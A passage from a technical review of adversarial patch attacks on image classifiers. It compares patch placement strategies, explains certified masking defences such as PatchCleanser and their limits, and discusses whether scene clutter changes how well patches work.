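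*Minority Reports Defense* describes a targeted, white-box attack on 100 images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels wide. The attack computed a new pattern for every possible patch position. It worked in at least one position on 19% of images with a 4-pixel patch, 45% with a 6-pixel patch and 80% with an 8-pixel patch. The 6-pixel patch covers 4.6% of the image and has 529 possible positions. On the images where it worked at all, it worked at an average of 41 positions, or 8% of the total. The average across all 100 images was 3.5%. A single finished patch moved around the image would probably work at fewer positions, since each of these patterns was computed for its own position.

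### Fixed, random and searched positions

Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, compared ways of choosing a patch's position. They attacked small ResNets on two datasets of 32 by 32 pixel images, CIFAR-10 (ten classes of animals and vehicles) and GTSRB (43 classes of German traffic signs). Their patches were image-specific and untargeted, and measured 8 by 8 pixels, which covered 6.25% of the image. No patch could overlap the central 10 by 10 pixels, where they assumed the essential features were, so 336 of the 625 possible positions remained.

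The fixed patch lay near the top left corner, just outside the central square. The random patch moved to a new random position each time the attack restarted. The optimised patch also started at a random position, but after each change to its pattern the attack tried moving it two pixels up, down, left and right, and kept the most damaging move. Rao and colleagues restarted every attack 33 times per image and counted the image as an error if any attempt succeeded. The table gives the share of images that each model got wrong, including those it got wrong without a patch.

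| Training | CIFAR-10, fixed | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, optimised | GTSRB, fixed | GTSRB, random | GTSRB, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 12.5% | 95.4% | 98.8% |
| Patches of random pixels | 94.5% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 6.7% | 69.2% | 79.9% |
| Adversarial, fixed position | 63.4% | 82.1% | 85.1% | 3.0% | 85.6% | 93.9% |
| Adversarial, random positions | 51.0% | 60.9% | 63.3% | 3.4% | 11.3% | 16.4% |
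| Adversarial, optimised positions | 27.9% | 39.6% | 45.1% | 3.3% | 7.4% | 10.6% |

On the ordinary traffic-sign model, error rises from 12.5% with the patch fixed in the corner to 95.4% with random positions. The random figure counts an image as an error if any of up to 33 positions fools the model, so it doesn't show that a typical position is far more vulnerable than the corner. If each position had an independent 9% chance of fooling the model, 33 attempts would fool it on 96% of images. The true average is probably higher than 9%, since some images are harder to attack than others, but the table doesn't show how much higher. Optimising the position added only 3.4 points, partly because the random attack had already tried so many positions.

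Rao and colleagues also varied the patch's size, using the optimised attack on the ordinary models. Error rose with size and levelled off at about 8 pixels on CIFAR-10, which is why they chose that size. On the traffic signs it dipped slightly at 11 pixels, which they suggest is because a patch this large has little room to move. An 11-pixel patch only just fits between the central square and the edge, and has 84 permitted positions, compared with 336 for an 8-pixel patch.

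### Training on patches, and attacking for longer

For the adversarially trained models in the table, each training batch was half clean images and half images with a freshly computed patch. Training a model with the patch in a single position protected it only at that position. On the traffic signs, such a model had an error rate of 3.0% with the patch in its training position and 85.6% with the patch in random positions, where a model trained on patches of random pixels had a lower error rate. Training on optimised positions gave the lowest error on both datasets against patches at random or optimised positions, without increasing the error on clean images.

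The advantage of training on optimised positions depends on the computing budget, because each search step takes extra runs of the model. When Rao and colleagues gave every training method the same number of runs on CIFAR-10, training on random positions led to 35.7% error against the optimised attack, compared with 56.5% for training on optimised positions. Training on image-specific patches also protected against universal ones. Under a universal patch aimed at one CIFAR-10 class, the ordinary model had 74.8% error, while the model trained with optimised positions had 9.1%, close to its 8.8% error on clean images.

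Short attacks can make a model look much safer than it is. Rao and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 model trained on random positions with patches at random positions, using three restarts and increasing numbers of steps:

| Steps | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 16.4% | 16.7% | 16.8% | 18.1% | 37.9% | 57.2% |

The error barely changed between 10 and 100 steps but tripled between 100 and 1,000, so a researcher who stopped at 100 might have wrongly concluded that the attack had converged. Increasing the restarts from 3 to 30 at 100 steps also raised the error, from 18.1% to 33.0%. A measured success rate is therefore only a minimum, and a stronger attack might do better even when the curve looks flat.

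### Later searches for the best position

Later studies also found that attackers gain from choosing the position along with the pattern. *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2022) compared six attacks on face recognition models. Two attacks with a fixed position succeeded 42% and 47% of the time on average, and one that varied only the position succeeded 39% of the time. Three attacks that varied both position and pattern reached 55%, 62% and 66%. The attacks differed in other ways, so the full gain of about 20 points isn't due to position alone. The gain from position was about eight points in the closest comparison, between the fixed-position attack at 47% and an adapted version of Rao and colleagues' method at 55%, both of which estimated gradients by querying the model.

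Even an ordinary picture can fool a classifier if an attacker searches for the right place to paste it. In *Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches*, Wei, Ruan and colleagues (2023) used ready-made pictures, such as cartoon stickers, and searched only for the position and angle. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 68.8% to 27.5%, a loss of 60% of its correct answers, and that of the vision transformer ViT-B/16 fell from 78.2% to 61.4%. When a study reports a best-position result, as PatchMap does, the benign patch it uses as a control must therefore be placed by the same search.

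In the same study, training with stickers at random positions gave limited protection against such a search. On a face classifier, the strongest search succeeded 84.3% of the time after ordinary training, 59.4% after training with stickers at random positions, and 1.6% after training with stickers at the most harmful positions.

### How double masking works

However long an attack runs, a better one may exist. A certified defence avoids this problem by proving that no patch up to a stated size can change the answer on a given image. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) describes one that works with any classifier. The defence covers parts of the image with blank squares, called masks, and compares the classifier's answers. It usually uses 36 masks, in six rows of six, which overlap enough that at least one completely hides the patch, wherever it is.

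1. The defence classifies the image 36 times, each time with one mask. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer.
2. If they disagree, it finds the most common answer and looks at each mask that gave a different one. It keeps that mask in place and adds each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask.
3. If all the answers with the second mask match the answer that the first mask gave alone, the defence returns that answer. Otherwise it rejects the answer and moves on to the next mask that disagreed with the majority.
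4. If it rejects them all, it returns the most common answer from the first round.

The guarantee holds for any image whose clean version the classifier labels correctly under every possible pair of masks. Suppose such an image shows a dog, and an attacker adds a patch that makes the model predict "cat". One of the masks hides the whole patch. With that mask in place, the patched and clean images are identical, so the model predicts "dog". The first-round predictions therefore can't all be "cat".

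If "cat" is the most common prediction, M, the mask that hides the patch, is one of the masks that give a different prediction. Adding any second mask to M is effectively the same as placing both masks on the clean image, so every prediction is "dog" and the defence accepts that label. If some other mask gives a wrong prediction in the minority, the second round will include that mask combined with M. The model then predicts "dog", and the defence rejects the wrong prediction because the second round wasn't unanimous. The attacker can't avoid this by changing the patch's pattern or position, even with full knowledge of the defence.

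To measure certified accuracy, the researchers take clean test images with known labels and check every pair of masks on each image. With 36 masks there are 666 pairs, counting each mask paired with itself. An image is certified only if the classifier labels it correctly under every pair.

### Why the guarantee weakens as patches grow

The masks have to be larger than the patch, because a patch can lie across the boundary between two of them. For an image n pixels wide, an assumed patch width p and k masks in each row, Xiang and colleagues set the distance s between neighbouring masks and the mask width m as follows:

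s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉

m = p + s − 1

The brackets mean rounding up. For a 32-pixel patch in a 224-pixel image, s is 33 and m is 64, so each mask has four times the patch's area. The next table applies the formula to other sizes, treating patches that cover 1% and 3% of the image as 23 and 39 pixels wide. The certified accuracies are for a vision transformer on ImageNet.

| Patch side (pixels) | Coverage | Mask side (pixels) | Most of the image that two masks can hide | Certified accuracy |
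|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 1% | 56 | 12.5% | 66.4% |
| 32 | 2% | 64 | 16% | 62.1% |
| 39 | 3% | 69 | 19% | 59.0% |
| 64 | 8% | 90 | 32% | 46.1% |
| 112 | 25% | 130 | 65% | 20.5% |

As the masks grow, it becomes more likely that some pair of them will hide whatever identifies the object and make the classifier mislabel the clean image. This lowers certified accuracy even though no attack takes place. An image without a certificate may still be safe from every patch.

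Using more masks per row allows each mask to be smaller but requires more computation. On 5,000 ImageNet images with a 2% patch, the 36-mask version certified 62.2% and took 0.67 seconds per image. A faster version with fewer masks certified 44.3% and took 0.08 seconds.

The defender must also choose p in advance. Overestimating the patch size lowers certified accuracy, while underestimating it voids the guarantee. A printed sticker that covers 2% of the frame from one metre away covers 3% from 82 centimetres, where a guarantee for 2% no longer applies.

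The defence's guarantee depends on the shape and number of patches as well as the total area they cover. Xiang and colleagues certified 68.2% of 500 ImageNet images against a square patch covering 1% of the image, but only 49.8% against every rectangle of that area, including long thin strips. They certified 45.8% against two 1% squares, compared with 63.2% against a single 2% square.

### Certified accuracy since 2021

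PatchCleanser more than doubled the previous best result of 26.0% for a 2% patch on ImageNet. Later researchers have tried to improve the classifier's training, the speed of the defence or the kind of guarantee. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, with a dash where there is no figure.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | 0.5% coverage | 1% | 2% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser, ResNet (2021) | about 82% | – | 58.4% | 53.0% | 50.0% |
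| PatchCleanser, vision transformer (2021) | about 84% | – | 66.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| Vision transformer trained on the hardest masks (2023) | 82.4% | – | – | 64.9% | – |
| CertMask, vision transformer (2025) | about 84% | – | 77.6% | 75.5% | 74.0% |
| PatchCURE, vision transformer (tested in 2026) | about 81% | 63.5% | – | 53.4% | – |
| MRCert, vision transformer (2026) | 81.3% | 57.8% | – | 39.5% | – |

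The 2023 row comes from a change in training. Xiang and colleagues had trained their classifiers on images with two large squares blanked out at random. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) describes a search for the pair of masks that harms the classifier most. The search finds the worst single mask, then the worst second mask to add to it, which takes 71 runs of the model instead of the 666 needed to try every pair.

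*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest figures, but its proofs don't fully support them. The defence uses a single round of masks, arranged so that exactly six of them hide the patch. If the classifier's answers on the masked images disagree and one class appears exactly six times, the defence returns that class. Otherwise it returns the most common answer. The theorems prove that the masks cover every possible patch, but not that this voting rule always gives the right answer.

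The voting rule can fail. Suppose there are 100 masks and the six that hide the patch give the correct label, "dog". If a seventh mask hides enough of the patch to disable it, "dog" appears seven times and "cat" 93 times. Neither label appears exactly six times, so the defence returns "cat". CertMask's 75.5% at 2% coverage is close to the 74.3% that Xiang and colleagues measured for the defence in *Minority Reports Defense*, which guarantees only detection of an attack, not a correct classification. Until someone proves that the voting rule is safe, 64.9% is the better-supported figure at 2%.

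Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, accepted a lower certified accuracy in order to certify answers on images that an attacker has already altered. PatchCleanser's certificate applies to a clean image, but the operator of a classifier doesn't know whether an incoming photograph already has a patch in it. MRCert, which uses up to four masks at once, gave the correct answer with a certificate on 24.8% of 500 test images with 32-pixel patches. PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, couldn't certify any.

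### Between the attack and the proof

Certified accuracy and accuracy under a real attack limit the true worst case from opposite sides. Let C be a defended model's clean accuracy, A its accuracy under some attack, and K its certified accuracy for the same patch size. The best possible attack does at least as much damage as the one tested, and it can't touch the certified images. The highest untargeted success rate that any attacker could reach therefore satisfies

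(C − A) / C ≤ worst-case success ≤ (C − K) / C

For PatchCleanser's vision transformer, the right-hand side is 21% at 1% coverage, 26% at 2% and 30% at 3%. Two studies from 2026 also provide accuracy under attack, which gives a lower limit:

| Defended model | Coverage | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Range for worst-case success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE, ImageNet | 2.0% | 81.4% | 62.2% | 53.4% | 24% to 34% |
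| PatchCleanser, traffic signs, ordinary training | 2.4% | 96.1% | 74.6% | 4.8% | 22% to 95% |
| PatchCleanser, traffic signs, trained on masked images | 2.4% | 93.7% | 85.7% | 60.0% | 9% to 36% |

The PatchCURE figures are from Zhou and colleagues. The range is narrow, though its lower end is approximate because they attacked only 500 images. The same attack reduced the undefended model's accuracy to zero.

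The traffic-sign figures come from *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026). With ordinary training, the range is so wide that we can infer almost nothing about the worst case from it. Often only the small symbol in the middle of a sign separates one class from another, and a single mask can hide it. On a smaller network tested in the paper, one mask near the border caused an error rate of about 3%, while one over the centre caused 50% to 59%. None of the 651 speed-limit signs was certified on that network, because 30, 50 and 80 look the same once a mask hides the digits.

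Training the classifier on images covered by the defence's own masks, with extra weight on the central ones, raised certified accuracy from 4.8% to 60.0%. The lower end of each traffic-sign range is also loose, because Saxena and colleagues computed each patch against the undefended classifier at one random position. An attacker who targeted the defence itself and searched for a position could probably do more damage.

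These upper limits apply only to the defended models. Croce and Hein's position search fooled an undefended DeiT-S on every image, using a patch that covered 0.5% of the area. The limits hold even if the attacker chooses a new pattern and position for every image. They also hold for a universal patch, but its success rate may be far lower.

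## Does a cluttered scene make the patch more or less effective?

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of how clutter affects patch attacks on classifiers, so it is unknown whether extra objects help or hinder the patch. Indirect evidence suggests that a picture is easier to attack when its main object is small. The averaging model used earlier predicts that the strength of the strongest object matters more than the number of objects.

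### Three ways to measure clutter

A scene can be cluttered because it contains many objects, because its background is busy, or because the main object fills little of the frame. These can vary separately. For example, a distant dog on an empty beach fills little of the frame, but the background is plain and there are no other objects.

The number of objects people find in an image depends on how closely they look. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) found objects from at least two ImageNet classes in 2,156 of 10,000 validation images. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) re-annotated all 50,000 validation images and gave 33.3% of them more than one label. They first asked annotators to mark every object, but later asked them to mark only those that stand out at first sight, because people could recognise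 the tiniest objects only from context. The annotators drew 96,051 boxes, nearly two per image, and flagged the objects a viewer notices immediately.

For the other two measures, Liang, Liu and Pun (2026), in *OTI*, provide usable definitions. Let o(u) equal one if pixel u belongs to the object and zero if it doesn't, and let t(u) be the output of a Sobel filter, which responds to changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels. For an image of N pixels,

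object share = (1/N) Σ_u o(u)

texture = (1/N) Σ_u |t(u)|

Averaging |t(u)| over only the pixels where o(u) is zero would give the texture of the background.

### The saliency argument

Brown and colleagues claimed that their patch works without any knowledge of the other items in the scene. Their argument has three premises:

1. A training photograph may show several items, but only one label counts as correct.
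2. The network therefore has to learn to detect the most salient item.
3. A patch can be much more salient to the network than any real object.

If all three are true, the network should report the patch and ignore everything else.

The first premise is true of ImageNet, as both sets of annotations show. But patches also work on models trained without the one-label rule. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob and Xiang, 2025) describes how patches severely degrade the performance of multi-label classifiers, which can identify several objects in the same picture. The one-label rule may make a classifier more vulnerable, but it can't be the only reason patches work.

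The second premise is only partly right, because ImageNet's labels don't reliably name the most salient item. The dataset's creators took each label from the search query used to find the photograph. They then asked annotators whether the picture contained that object and told them to ignore clutter. Tsipras and colleagues had annotators choose the main object in each image, and in 650 of the 2,156 multi-object images, most chose a different object from the one in the label. The models still predicted the ImageNet label far more often than if they had picked one of the objects at random.

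One example is the "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet that often appears in photographs with a larger, more prominent military uniform. A model can learn that the helmet usually determines the label. Networks learn which items tend to determine the label, so a small but distinctive item can outweigh a larger one. This arguably strengthens the case that patches can work, since a patch then needs to be distinctive rather than large.

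### Is the patch really salient?

The main objection to the third premise comes from the gradient repair test by Karmon and colleagues, in which the square that changed most rarely overlapped the patch. When the model classified a killer whale as a baseball, many of the changes fell on the patch, but many others accentuated the whale's body. Changing the image to make "baseball" less likely, rather than "killer whale" more likely, also altered pixels outside the patch at least as much as those inside it.

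Heatmap results are mixed. For the ordinary corner patches of Subramanya and colleagues, 76% of the Grad-CAM heatmap fell on the patch in targeted attacks and 51% in untargeted ones. But for the nearly invisible patches in *IAP*, the heatmap's peak lay outside the patch in 54% of cases on a ResNet-50 and in more than 70% on the other networks. The *IAP* patches keep much of the original picture, so they differ greatly from a toaster sticker.

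The disagreement is partly about what "salient" means. A gradient measures which pixels would most easily change the classifier's current answer, while Brown and colleagues' conclusion requires only that the patch supply more evidence for its class than any object supplies for its own. The extremely large local logits that Xiang and colleagues found on a ResNet-50 support that weaker claim. The gradient result is therefore evidence against the network singling out the patch, but the patch could still outscore the objects.

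### What the argument predicts

Suppose an object that fills a fraction a of the frame gives its class a logit of 20a, and a patch that covers a fraction c gives "toaster" a logit of 120c. All other logits are zero, and the patch lies on empty background. A patch that covers 5% of the frame then gives "toaster" a logit of 6.

| Scene | Scores of the real objects | Answer with a 5% patch | Coverage the patch must exceed |
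|---|---|---|---|
| Dog filling 60% of the frame | dog 12 | dog | 10% |
| The same dog, plus a ball filling 10% | dog 12, ball 2 | dog | 10% |
| Dog filling 15% | dog 3 | toaster | 2.5% |
| Dog, cat and chair, each filling 20% | 4 each | toaster | 3.3% |

The patch only has to outscore the strongest object in the scene, so adding a ball beside a large dog doesn't change the patch's effectiveness. Shrinking the dog makes the patch much more effective. Several medium-sized objects also make it more effective if they take up space that one large object would otherwise fill.

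Other objects in the scene can lower the model's confidence in the target class even when they don't change its top answer. If the patch gives "toaster" a score of 6 and one other object's class scores 4, the softmax over those two classes gives "toaster" 88%. With three objects of different classes, each scoring 4, "toaster" gets 71%. A study that requires 90% confidence for success could therefore find that clutter weakens a patch, while a study that counts only the top answer finds no difference.

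A second object in the scene should help untargeted attacks more than targeted ones. If "dog" scores 6, "ball" scores 5 and "toaster" scores 0, the attacker needs to shift the difference between two scores by slightly more than 1 to get the answer "ball", but by more than 6 to get "toaster". However, the picture contains a ball, so "ball" counts as wrong only because each image has a single correct label. Untargeted success on such images can therefore overstate how badly the patch disrupts the classification.

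Vision transformers could behave differently because objects and the patch compete for attention. In the earlier example with 197 tokens, a patch whose attention score was 5 above the rest received 43% of the weight. If ten object tokens scored 3 above the rest, the patch's share would fall to 28%. Clutter might therefore protect the model if the objects attract attention and the attacker can't raise the patch's score to compensate.

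### Evidence from scenes with several objects

The printed sticker test included a banana and a notebook, but Brown and colleagues didn't report results with objects added or removed. The test shows that a patch can fool the classifier despite other objects in one scene, but it doesn't measure how much those objects affect the patch's success.

Their digital tests used random ImageNet images, many of which must have contained several objects. If a third of the images did, and the patch failed in 10% of trials overall, it must have succeeded in at least 70% of trials on the multi-object images, even if every failure fell on them:

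1 − 0.10 / 0.333 = 0.70

The lower count of 21.6% from Tsipras and colleagues implies that the toaster patch, at 10% coverage, succeeded in at least 54% of cluttered scenes. Clutter could still have weakened the patch considerably.

In the real-toaster control, pasting a photograph of a toaster into the scene seldom made the model predict "toaster". As the example of the dog and the ball would suggest, an additional ordinary object evidently doesn't take over the prediction just by being there.

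Tsipras and colleagues tested classifiers on images without patches and found that accuracy was about 10 points lower on multi-object images than on single-object ones, across all the models they tested. The gap nearly disappeared when they counted the label of any object in the image as correct. The models were often choosing between objects that were really there, so the right class probably has a smaller lead in many of these images. That should make untargeted attacks easier, but it doesn't show that a patch could more easily produce a specific target class such as "toaster".

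### Some pictures resist almost every patch

Karmon and colleagues published a table of the average confidence that their in-range universal patches produced, for 40 source classes (what the picture showed) and 14 target classes. A selection follows:

| Source class | Baseball | Tree frog | Muzzle | iPod | Volcano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic gown | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hatchet | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
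| Brown bear | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Barbershop | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Banana | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.06 |
| Wing | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The "baseball" patch produced an average confidence above 0.9 on 36 of the 40 source classes. The "volcano" patch averaged 0.11 over all the source classes and never exceeded 0.49. Karmon and colleagues suggest that a class defined by its overall shape, such as "volcano", is harder to express in a small patch than one defined by local detail, such as "baseball". The "volcano" patch did badly on nearly every kind of picture, so its weakness probably comes from the target class rather than the scenes.

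Differences between the rows are more relevant to clutter. Nearly every patch failed on "academic gown" and "hatchet", so something about those pictures must have made them harder to attack. It could be a large object, a plain background, or a class that the network recognises with an unusually large margin. The table can't show which, because Karmon and colleagues didn't record the size of the objects or what else was in the pictures.

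Two other rows show that the class name reveals little about the patch's success. The average confidence over the 14 targets was high for both "barbershop" (0.76) and "wing" (0.82), although barbershop scenes are probably more cluttered. Volkov and colleagues found a television, a keyboard, a vase and two clocks in one photograph of a barbershop, while pictures labelled "wing" presumably often show an aeroplane's wing against the sky.

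The rows may also be based on very few images. If the table comes from the 100 test images that Karmon and colleagues used elsewhere, each source class had 2.5 images on average, and one unusual photograph of a gown could account for much of the gown row.

### Does a small object make the attack easier?

Liang, Liu and Pun ranked the ImageNet validation images by the texture inside the main object, a measure that is low when the object is small or smooth. They attacked the images with faint changes to every pixel, computed on one model and tested on others. On the tenth of images with the lowest values, untargeted attacks succeeded 13.4 percentage points more often than on randomly chosen images, and targeted attacks succeeded 6.8 points more often. The share of the image that the object fills, taken alone, generally predicted success better than the texture of the whole image did.

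The untargeted figure probably overstates the effect, because it includes mistakes the model would have made without an attack. The paper notes that small, weakly textured objects are harder to classify. The targeted figure largely avoids this problem. Neither figure comes from a patch attack, and unlike faint noise, a patch can hide a small object completely.

Xiang and colleagues found a similar pattern in tests of their double-masking defence for patches covering 2% of the image. Certified accuracy was generally higher for larger objects, with object size measured as the combined area of the boxes around the labelled objects. They point out that a patch can cover a small object entirely. The masks in their certification test hide even more than the patch does. The result therefore concerns hiding evidence and does not show how effective a patch is when it sits beside a small object and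 adds evidence for another class.

The results of those tests varied with the object's class as well as its size. The defence certified every image of some classes, including "hamster" and "rapeseed", but only 4% of images of "Appenzeller" (a Swiss dog breed) and "screen". Anyone who compares small and large objects without accounting for class could easily mistake such differences for an effect of size.

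The choice of images can also affect results by chance. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, studied 19,025 images that seven models all classified correctly. Across random sets of 1,000 of these images, the success rate of faint attacks on models not used to compute them differed by up to 12.5 percentage points. Ordinary noise or a change of contrast made at least one model misclassify about half of the images. A difference of a few points between cluttered and plain photographs would therefore be weak evidence that clutter matters, unless the two sets were otherwise similar.

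### An experiment that would settle it

An easy first test could use the PatchMap data on placement. Kimhi and colleagues didn't break down their results by the number or size of objects, but their images come from the same validation set that Volkov and colleagues annotated, so a researcher could match the annotations to the results. With 2,000 images, of which perhaps a third have several labels, the comparison could detect a difference of roughly five points or more. It would still be between different photographs, which also differ in class and margin.

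A controlled experiment would build the scenes instead. The researcher would cut out objects and paste them onto backgrounds, changing one thing at a time:

- **Number of objects:** one to four, with the main object's size and position unchanged.
- **Object share:** for example 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the frame, with no other objects.
- **Background texture:** plain, moderate or busy, without recognisable objects.

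The same universal patch would appear at the same size and position in every version, without touching an object. A grey patch in the same place would show which scenes the model gets wrong without the attack. Pasted objects can look unnatural, so the single-object scenes would need to be composites too. Cropping out the other objects wouldn't be a fair substitute, because it would also remove surroundings that seem to help the model. When Volkov and colleagues cropped images to leave one annotated object in each, accuracy was 10 to 14 points lower than on full images.

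The researcher should record logits as well as success rates, and count predictions of another object in the scene separately from predictions of something absent. About 1,600 images per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points in success rate when the rate is near 50%. If the averaging model is right, targeted success should fall as the main object grows but hardly change when smaller objects are added.

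A researcher could test the saliency argument by training two copies of one network on the same photographs, one with a single label per image and the other with every valid label. If patches are so effective because of the one-label rule, a patch computed for the second copy should have to cover more of the image than one computed for the first to make the network output "toaster" and not "banana".
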